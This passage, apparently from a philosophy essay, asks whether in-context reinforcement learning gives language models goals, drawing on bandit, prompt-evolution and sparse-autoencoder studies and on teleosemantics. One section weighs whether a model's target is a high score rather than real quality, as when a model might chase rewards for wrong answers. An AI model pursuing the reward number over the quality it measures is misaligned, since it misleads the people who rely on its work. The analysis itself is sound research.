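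Scores from the same model can still select among its attempts, just as a trainer's own standard can shape what a dog learns. But the standard is then the model's own judgement, and the rules of arithmetic affect the process only through that judgement. If GPT-4.1 wrongly rates a dead end as promising, the record favours returning to it. The selection therefore cannot correct a mistake that the ratings also contain.

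### When a program discards the failures

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, studied a simpler task. A model received a query, such as a bank customer's message, and had to assign it to one of up to 150 categories. It was told only whether its answer was right, so a wrong answer didn't reveal the correct category, just as pulling one arm of a slot machine doesn't reveal what another would have paid. The feedback was a sentence of praise or criticism, which the researchers expected to suit language models better than a number.

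They compared three ways of building the context:

- Naive keeps every past query, answer and piece of feedback until the context is full.
- Naive+ keeps only the episodes in which the answer was right.
- Stochastic also stores only right answers, and for each new query it includes each stored episode with a probability of 0.1.

On Banking77, a task with 77 categories, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17% to 10% with Naive but rose from 15% to 65% with Naive+ and from 17% to 66% with Stochastic. The model reached 85% when given as many correct examples as its context could hold. Larger models generally learned more. With Stochastic, the smallest version of Qwen2.5 ended at 36% and the largest at 79%.

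In both successful methods, a program outside the model discards the failures. Every episode left in the context has the same praise, so the model has no bad answers to compare with the good ones. The model continues a list of correct examples, which language models could already do. The random sampling in Stochastic makes the model's answers more varied, which gives the program more to select from, but the sampling itself doesn't select anything because it ignores how useful an episode is.

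Monea and colleagues acknowledge that the method resembles giving the model ordinary worked examples, but point out that here the model has to find the correct answers itself. In another experiment they replaced the category names with meaningless codes, so the model could not guess a category from its name. Llama's accuracy on Banking77 still rose from 2% to 45% with Naive+. In tests with such codes, accuracy did not improve when the researchers withheld feedback. Each example was in the context because the model had once given that answer and it had been right. The consequences of the model's earlier answers therefore explain its later ones, although a program carried out the selection.

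The results for Stochastic with the failures left in tell us more about what the model does by itself:

| Feedback in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 17% | 25% |
| Right answers only | 66% | 81% |
| Right and wrong answers, with feedback | 46% | 58% |
| Right and wrong answers, 10% of feedback reversed | 39% | 59% |
| Right and wrong answers, no feedback | 31% | 39% |
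| Right and wrong answers, all feedback reversed | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers only | 21% | 21% |

When the program stores everything, the sampling no longer depends on success. Accuracy was still 15 to 19 points higher with feedback than without it, so the model must have made some use of the praise and criticism. Without feedback, accuracy still rose by about 14 points on both tasks, though Monea and colleagues call these gains negligible. Some of the improvement therefore came from seeing queries and answers of the right kind, regardless of their consequences.

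### Too little variation

Selection requires the model to try different options, which early language models often failed to do. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems with the full history in the prompt. The main problem had five buttons. One gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%.

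In over 60% of 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the best button only a handful of times. It typically stopped choosing that button early and never went back. In other configurations, the model failed because it chose all the buttons about equally often. Only one tested combination of model and prompt worked. It used GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked it to reason step by step, and gave each button's average reward instead of the raw history. The same combination failed with the raw history, so here too success depended on a program outside the model, which computed the averages.

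A simple greedy rule, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues used for comparison, shows how such a failure arises. It tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward. If the best button gives nothing on its only trial while another gives a reward, the best button's average stays at 0 and the rule never presses it again. Reward explains why the rule keeps pressing the other button, so getting stuck is not evidence that a system doesn't target reward.

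These models date from 2023, and later ones do better in some settings. GPT-4.1 solved 84% of the Game of 24 problems with a prompt that named exploration as an option but left the choice to the model. Monea and colleagues still had to add a lot of randomness when they used models from 2024. In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that language models in bandit tasks often needed outside help and did not match standard algorithms. None of these results covers the leading models of 2026.

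### Features that resemble temporal difference errors

If a language model learns from rewards without a program to select for it, something in its activations has to track those rewards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for this tracking in Llama 3 70B. Their main task had two steps. The model first chose left or right, which took it to one of two places but never earned a reward. It then chose left or right again and received a reward. To do well, the model had to choose its first move for the reward it could get from the second.

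The prompt told Llama to maximize reward and to explore at first, and the researchers randomized its choices in the first 7 of 30 episodes. Llama then scored well above chance, while the 8B version did not. The researchers also measured how well simple learning models fit Llama's choices, with lower numbers meaning a better fit. Q-learning, which credits earlier choices for later rewards, scored 2,729, and a version that considered only immediate reward scored 2,864. A rule of repeating past choices scored 5,745, which is worse than chance, so Llama was not just continuing a pattern.

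The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error, the gap between the value Q-learning predicted and the value that resulted. Like that error, the feature jumped when the researchers unexpectedly changed the rewards or where a choice led. Setting it to zero made Llama perform worse and behave less like Q-learning. Making it strongly negative weakened the traces of values and errors in later layers.

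The intervention is the most important evidence, because a correlation alone could be a by-product of some other process. The correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and Demircan and colleagues say that the match is imperfect and that they don't know which circuit produces the feature. As a control, they switched off the feature that correlated least with the error, and Llama's choices became no less like Q-learning's. This is a fairly weak control, because that feature may play no part in the task. A feature that was equally active but unrelated to reward would have been better.

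Even a perfect match would be stronger evidence about mechanism than about goals. In another task, which had no rewards, Llama received a sequence of words from a random walk through a network of 15 connected points and had to predict the next word. The researchers found similar features that tracked errors in predicting where the walk would go. Switching off the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Temporal difference errors are a general way of learning what tends to come later, and a system can use them to predict rewards without pursuing those rewards.

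In the two-step task, Llama's first move earned no reward, and its choices fit those of a learner that values moves for what they lead to. Valuing moves this way is part of Butlin's standard for agency. The standard also requires that the process have the function of promoting reward. Whether it does depends on the history of the process, so a feature in the activations can't establish it.

### Prompts that evolve

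Selection is much easier to find in *GEPA*, by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), which describes a method for improving the instructions in a prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. The method keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of problems.

2. It collects the scores, the model's reasoning and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.

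3. A language model reads this material and writes a changed version of the prompt.

4. The method runs the new version on the same batch. If the new version scores higher than its parent, it joins the pool. Otherwise the method discards it.

Agrawal and colleagues draw parents from prompts that do best on at least one validation problem, and favor those that do best on many. Picking only the prompt with the best average could trap the search at a mediocre solution. When the budget runs out, the method returns the prompt with the best average. Across six tasks, it scored 6% higher on average than a standard reinforcement learning method that changes weights, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

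One of their prompts began as a single line telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of documents already found. It grew into a page of advice, including a warning not to merely rephrase the question. If the warning is still there because prompts containing it found more of the missing documents, then its function is to make the model search for what is missing, by the same reasoning as for zebra stripes. The warning also meets Millikan's test for copying, since later prompts contain it because earlier ones did. A line that survived only because it was in the same prompt as the warning would have no such function.

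The variation here is directed, because a language model writes each change in response to earlier failures. But the changed prompt still has to outscore its parent, so there is also real selection. The prompts draw on one limited budget of trial runs, so they affect one another's chances of being copied. Garson's condition about shared resources therefore seems to hold.

### What acquires the function

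In Agrawal and colleagues' method, the text acquires the function. The model that uses the finished prompt doesn't need to receive the scores or the discarded versions, and its activations have no history beyond the current problem. When the model follows the warning and searches for a missing document, its behaviour gets a derived function from the prompt.

Monea and colleagues' program also keeps text because of its effects, but the text's function is less clear. The program stores an answer because it was right when the model gave it, not because it later proved useful as an example. A correct answer to an unusual query might mislead the model about ten later queries, and the program would still keep it. So the program doesn't select answers for being helpful examples. Selection better explains the model's habit of giving this answer to this kind of query, since the habit persists because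 the answer was right.

Song and colleagues' method does not select text, because it keeps both good and bad attempts in the context. The activations are also poor candidates for what is selected, since they depend on the current prompt and nothing keeps one pattern over another because of its reward. An approach can recur, however, such as starting with 9 + 10 − 13. The disposition to use it belongs to the model and the stored record together. Nothing would lead the model to favor this start without the record, and a weaker model given the same record might not improve.

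So the combined system is the best candidate for having goals when the model itself responds to the scores. This fits Butlin's view that goals belong to whole systems. It also means the target can change when someone edits the record, even if the model stays the same.

### The number, the quality or the approval

Even if the own-history reading of Song and colleagues' experiments is right, the target could still be a high number, the quality that the number measures, or the approval of whoever supplies the number.

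Going by the history, the model's goal seems to be a high score rather than a good solution. A score of 0 would count against repeating an approach even if the solution was correct, and a score of 3 would count in favour of repeating a hopeless start. Quality affects later attempts mainly by affecting the score. The model is more like the rat that presses for saccharin than like Dretske's bacteria, because pointing north would not have helped the bacteria survive if the sediment had been somewhere else.

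One of the paper's example prompts, from ScienceWorld, shows how far the reward can diverge from the quality of an attempt. The task is to change the state of water. One attempt goes to the bathroom (3 points), focuses on the water there (66 points) and later turns on a stove (2 points), but it fails with 71 points because the water never changes state. The next attempt repeats the two moves that earned 69 points and fails too. The reward in the abstract-writing task, ROUGE recall, also measured something narrower than quality. It doesn't penalize extra words, so an abstract could score well while getting the findings wrong.

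Monea and colleagues' results with reversed feedback point the other way. The model was criticized for right answers and praised for wrong ones, a setup that resembles the reversed reward input Hubinger proposed. The model still had other evidence about what was correct, because the category names have meanings. A model pursuing praise could have earned it almost every time by answering wrongly. Instead, accuracy rose from 17% to 28% on Banking77 and from 25% to 45% on CLINC150, so the share of answers that would earn praise fell from 83% to 72% and from 75% to 55%, respectively.

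Llama's behaviour there was evidently not aimed at praise. Its prompt told it to answer correctly, and it seems to have done so to some extent despite the feedback. But this model was also poor at learning from accurate criticism, so it may have largely ignored the feedback instead of weighing it against the instruction. A stronger model playing the Game of 24 would make a better test, because it can check for itself whether an expression equals 24. Researchers could give expressions that equal 24 a score of 0 and reward ones that equal 23. If the model switched to 23 without being told to seek reward, that would be good evidence that the scores themselves had set a target.

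These experiments offer less support for approval as the target. A program or a separate call to a model supplied the feedback, and approval never differed from the score or sentence that expressed it. A user could separate them by typing a 1 after an answer and then explaining that they had meant 10. Current models would probably treat the answer as good from then on, which would mean they were using the number as evidence of what the user thought. That habit would probably come from outer training, since no earlier score in the context had rewarded it.

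## Contexts that record someone else's experience

When a rat or a distilled transformer adapts to reward, its own earlier actions caused the rewards. But a program can also fill a network's context with actions and rewards that came from someone else or from a random number generator. The network can then respond to a record of success without having succeeded at anything. The own-history reading depends on what actually happened, so under it two identical logs must count differently if only one records the network's own actions and their results.

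### A transformer trained on other agents' logs

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, developed a network for supplied logs, the decision-pretrained transformer. They built each training example in four steps:

1. They drew a random task.

2. They collected a log D of someone acting in that task. Each entry contains a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation.

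3. They drew a separate situation s and worked out the best action there, a*. They could do this because they knew the task.

4. They trained the transformer to predict a* from s and D.

The loss for one example is

L(θ) = −Σ log M_θ(a* | s, Dⱼ),

where M_θ is the probability that the transformer gives to the best action, Dⱼ is the first j entries of the log, and the sum covers every j. Unlike the loss in algorithm distillation, this one ignores what the logger did next. The transformer can therefore learn from logs of aimless behaviour.

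After training, Lee and colleagues froze the transformer's weights and used it in two ways. With a supplied log, it takes the action with the highest predicted probability of being the best. When it starts with an empty log, it samples actions from these probabilities, and a program adds the results of each episode to the log.

The decision-pretrained transformer did well in both settings. On bandit problems with five arms, it matched the best standard algorithms. In a version of Dark Room with 100 cells, the researchers trained it on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. The random wandering in the supplied logs earned an average of 1.1 over 100 steps, while the transformer earned 61.5. When a log contained a step onto the goal, the transformer walked straight there. A distilled transformer did worse with random logs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its training, which taught it to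 improve on the behaviour in its context rather than to find the best action. With self-collected logs, the decision-pretrained transformer solved new rooms faster on average than the distilled one.

In another experiment, the goal stayed in one corner but the actions had different effects in each task. Given a log of 100 steps, the transformer worked out 20 new arrangements of these effects and matched the best possible return. A network can therefore adapt very well to rewards it had no part in producing, and using the rewards in a context well is not enough to show that they selected the network's behaviour.

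### Posterior sampling

Lee and colleagues never trained the transformer to explore, but it explores about as well as algorithms designed to do so. It can do this because its predictions reflect uncertainty. Suppose one of two arms pays on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and either arm is equally likely to be the better one. The log contains a single pull of the left arm, which paid nothing. Among training tasks with this log, right is the better arm in

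(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

of cases. The transformer minimizes its loss by giving right a probability of 0.8 and left 0.2. If it then draws its action from these probabilities, it will still try left one time in five.

An older method, posterior sampling, would do the same. It calculates how probable each possible task is given the log, draws one task according to those probabilities, and takes the best action for that task. For many problems this calculation requires too much computation, but the transformer avoids it by predicting the best action directly. Lee and colleagues prove that the two methods behave identically if the transformer has fitted its training distribution perfectly. For tasks with more than one step, the proof requires a slightly modified transformer that also takes into account its own earlier moves in the episode.

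Posterior sampling never takes an action just for the information it brings. In Wang and colleagues' machine with eleven arms, the eleventh arm was always a poor choice in itself but identified the arm with a reward of 5. A decision-pretrained transformer would learn that the eleventh arm is never the best, so it would try only the other ten until it found the right one. Its total over five pulls would average 11, compared with 20.55 for pulling the eleventh arm first and then the arm it identifies. The mechanism reading therefore gives the two networks' pulls different functions, because outer training favoured a high total in Wang and colleagues' network and naming the best arm in the transformer.

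### Whether it matters who kept the log

Lee and colleagues also show that, under the same assumption of a perfect fit, it makes no difference which method gathered the training logs, provided the methods can produce the same logs and choose actions using only the log so far. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) includes this result in a more general theory. The transformer's own choices also depend only on the log so far, so in theory it should treat its own experience and someone else's the same way. In most of the bandit experiments, Lee and colleagues shuffled the log so that the transformer could not use the order of events.

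The result does not hold if the logger knew something that the log leaves out. Suppose the training logs came from an expert who knew the better arm and pulled it 90% of the time. The failed pull of the left arm still counts against left, but the expert's choice of left now counts in its favour. The weights are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 for left and 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 for right, so there is a 69% probability that left is the better arm. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a transformer trained on logs biased towards expert choices became less likely to take actions that the logger had rarely taken.

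How the transformer treats a log depends on who kept the logs it was trained on. It has no access to the real origin of a log it receives later, so it can only treat that log as the kind it was trained on.

The need to know the best action limits the method, because companies often have large archives of mediocre behaviour and no record of what would have been best. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, trained a transformer on such logs alone. It learns to predict the loggers' own actions, but each action counts in the loss with the weight

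exp(A/η),

where A is the action's advantage, meaning how much more reward it led to than the logger's average choice in that situation, and η controls how strongly this matters. Suppose the loggers chose two actions equally often, with advantages of 1 and −1. With η = 1 the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, and the loss is lowest when the transformer gives the better action a probability of 2.72/(2.72 + 0.37) = 0.88. Since nobody supplies the advantages, Dong and colleagues trained two further transformers to estimate them.

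In Dark Room, Dong and colleagues used training logs that averaged less than 30% of the best possible reward. On new goals, the transformer trained on these logs started out behind both the distilled and the decision-pretrained transformers but soon overtook them. It clearly beat a version trained without the weights. On bandits, it did slightly worse than the decision-pretrained transformer, which had learned from correct answers. Dong and colleagues concede that the method needs logs from policies that earned reasonable rewards, and that purely random logs would probably not be enough.

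These weights make outer training look more like selection, because an action counts for more if it had good effects. But the loggers' actions produced those effects, and the network took no actions during its training. On the mechanism reading, its later choices have the derived function of earning more than the loggers did. A distilled transformer's choices would instead have the function of matching a learner, even if both networks received the same log.

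### The same log, earned and invented

Suppose A and B are two copies of a decision-pretrained transformer, facing machines of the kind described above. A pulls left and gets 0. It then pulls right four times and gets 1, 1, 0 and 1. B has not pulled anything. A random number generator happens to print the same five actions and results, and an experimenter pastes them into B's context.

Each result multiplies or divides the odds by four, so the log gives odds of 64 to 1 in favour of right. Both networks now give right a probability of about 98%. Their weights and contexts are the same, so their activations are too, and no test of their next choice could distinguish them.

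On the own-history reading, A's preference for right has the function of getting payouts, because payouts from earlier pulls sustained it. B's preference lacks this function because nothing B did had any effects. This difference doesn't change the next pull, but it reflects a real difference in how each preference depends on the machine. If the arms of A's machine had been swapped, A would probably have ended up preferring left. B would have preferred right whatever its machine was like, because its log had nothing to do with any machine.

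On the mechanism reading, both preferences have the derived function of picking the better arm, so if right is the worse arm, both networks fail by the same standard. This reading also explains why B's log is misleading and not just meaningless. In training, a 1 in the log reliably came from the current task, so the network's procedure treats a 1 as evidence about the machine. The own-history reading can't explain this by itself, because B has no history in which a 1 meant anything.

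A view based only on present structure gives A and B the same target. This is attractive if we want targets to help predict behaviour, since everything that determines the next pull is the same in both. But the view has to explain, without using history, what makes a payout a success and not just something that happens.

### Swampman and lucky networks

Philosophers have long discussed a more extreme version of B. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys his body nearby. By coincidence, the tree's matter turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends. Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise them, because it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts at all. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* opens with Davidson's passage. Many critics of selected effects theories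 think that Swampman obviously has thoughts, and that the theories are wrong because they imply it doesn't.

Coelho Mollo and Millière construct two similar cases in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. In one, Swamp LLM, an untrained language model's random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. They say its internal states are not about anything, because the states carry no information about the world and, without a history of learning, there is no principled way to count some outputs as correct and others as mistakes.

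In the Lucky Pre-Training thought experiment, a model trained only to predict text ends up, by coincidence, with the same weights as a model that was also fine-tuned on human preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the first model has whatever functions text prediction can give, but that its states lack the functions that preference tuning gave the same states in the second model.

B resembles the lucky model more than the swamp model, because its weights have a real history and only its context lacks one. By the same reasoning, B keeps the functions that come from outer training and lacks any that A gained from its pulls. The verdict on Lucky Pre-Training therefore allows two histories to contribute functions separately, as the own-history reading requires, but it doesn't show that five pulls of an arm are the right kind of history.

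Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the swamp model could gain functions fairly quickly with fine-tuning, and that even a brief learning history would start the process. This helps answer the objection to the own-history reading that a context is too short. But fine-tuning changes weights, so someone who thinks that only lasting changes count could accept their claim and still deny that a context can give a model functions.

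One common reply to Swampman is that he doesn't matter because he could only arise by a miracle. Abram Demski discusses this reply in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* and credits it to the philosopher David Papineau. On this view, a theory of meaning is like the theory that water is H₂O, which has to fit the actual world and not every imaginable substance. The reply doesn't work for B. A generator would rarely print one particular log, but it prints some log every time, and anyone can paste that log into a context. Networks with invented pasts are easy to make, so a theory of networks' targets has to cover them.

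### Functions without history

Demski distinguishes two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if a past process optimized it, and structurally optimized if treating it as optimized predicts its features well. Swampman is optimized only in the structural sense. So is a cloud of gas whose particles happen to spell "1+1=2" for an instant, which must happen somewhere in a large enough universe. Demski sees this as a choice between the two senses more than a problem to solve. In Demski's view, people who want to say that the gas means nothing should choose the historical sense, and those who want Swampman to have thoughts should choose the structural sense and accept that the gas has meaning too.

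A commenter on the post tries to avoid this choice. The gas has no mechanism that produces or uses the symbols, while Swampman has mechanisms for both. B's network also has a mechanism that uses logs, regardless of what produced this one. The commenter admits that without history it may be unclear what the mechanism's states are for. This seems to be the main difficulty, because the structure of B's procedure for turning a log into a choice of arm fits "choose the arm that gives reward" and "choose the arm that training would have marked correct" equally well.

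Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that teleosemantic theories face a dilemma if they ignore history and base a mental state's function, and so what it represents, on what a system is disposed to do. On Timothy Schroeder's version, for example, a toad's brain state represents prey only if the toad's visual system would change the state when it didn't match whether prey was present. On Bence Nanay's version, a state that guides action represents something if carrying information about that thing would contribute to the animal's fitness.

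Whether a system would do these things depends on its surroundings, but judging by its actual surroundings would rule out content too often. A blindfolded person can have visual hallucinations with content, even though their visual system would not correct itself. An animal in a sheltered reserve can still act, even though it might have no way to increase its fitness.

A defender could say that the disposition is still there but something blocks it. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve under standard conditions, which don't include cling film. Hundertmark replies that for a brain, standard conditions are those in which everything works as designed, and that design in organisms comes from selection, so the defence depends on history again. He presents this last step as plausible rather than proven, and allows that someone might define standard conditions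 without history or base functions on types of system instead of individuals. But he thinks both options have further problems.

The dilemma applies to the two networks. Suppose A and B aim at payouts because they would switch arms if the right arm stopped paying. They would switch only while a program adds their results to the log. If someone freezes the log, neither network will switch, so on this view both lose their target although nothing inside them has changed. Training does not support the reply that adding results is the standard condition, because Lee and colleagues trained the transformer entirely on logs it had not produced. If training determines what is standard, A's log is the exception. The designers did intend both uses, but appealing to their intentions, like appealing to training, is an appeal to history.

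Garson makes a broader version of the charge in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, arguing that the main rivals of selected effects theories all implicitly rely on history. One appeals to what is typical of a species, another to the species' natural habitat, and a third needs history to explain malfunction. Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, disputes this for at least two of Garson's targets, so the question remains open.

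Garson also argues in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* that a spontaneous duplicate's heart would pump blood but would have no mechanism for pumping, because mechanisms have functions and functions require history. If he is right, the mechanism reading depends on the past as much as the own-history reading does. It would then apply to B only because B's weights came from training, and it would not apply to a swamp network.

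### Whether a log can pass on a function

A defender of the own-history reading might want to attribute a target to some networks with supplied logs, since much human knowledge is second-hand. Someone who learns from a neighbour which well is safe has a useful habit of going there, even though only the neighbour ever fell ill from the other well. Perhaps A's log could pass on a function to a third copy, C, in the same way.

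This is plausible for C. If A's payouts had been different, C's preference would have been different too, which is close to Millikan's test for copying. C might even count as the same system as A. Only the log connects A to its earlier pulls, since its weights never changed. If A's computer broke down and an operator loaded the log into another copy, we would probably say A had carried on. The reply is weaker if C has different weights, because then only the log carries over.

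But testimony alone does not give C a function. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, carrying information and having the function of carrying it are separate requirements, so a log can pass on the information that right pays without passing on the function of getting payouts.

The random loggers in Dark Room wandered around a room, and some stepped on the goal. They wandered the same way before and after reaching it, so reward had not selected any of their behaviour. Their logs contain true information about the goal but no learned habit of getting reward for the transformer to inherit. The transformer still walks straight to the goal. Inheritance therefore can't explain why adaptation to supplied logs works in general. At most, it gives a function to networks whose loggers were themselves learning.

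A random number generator produced B's log, so the log has nothing to pass on. No one pulled an arm, no payout kept a habit going, and the log carries no information about B's machine. If an experimenter had written the log to make B choose right, it would have a purpose, but that purpose would be to steer B, not to get payouts. A defender of the own-history reading should accept that B's first pull gets no function from its context, and that any function it has comes from outer training.

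This lasts only until B begins to act. Demski makes a similar suggestion about Swampman, whose thoughts might mean nothing at first but would soon mean something, because his brain would keep correcting them against what he saw. Suppose left is really the arm that pays 80% of the time. B starts at 64 to 1 in favour of right, but each pull of either arm has an 80% chance of dividing those odds by four and only a 20% chance of multiplying them by four. B's own results take five pulls on average to cancel the invented ones. If B then settles on left, it does so because of payouts it earned itself, even though the five invented entries remain in its context and still count against left.
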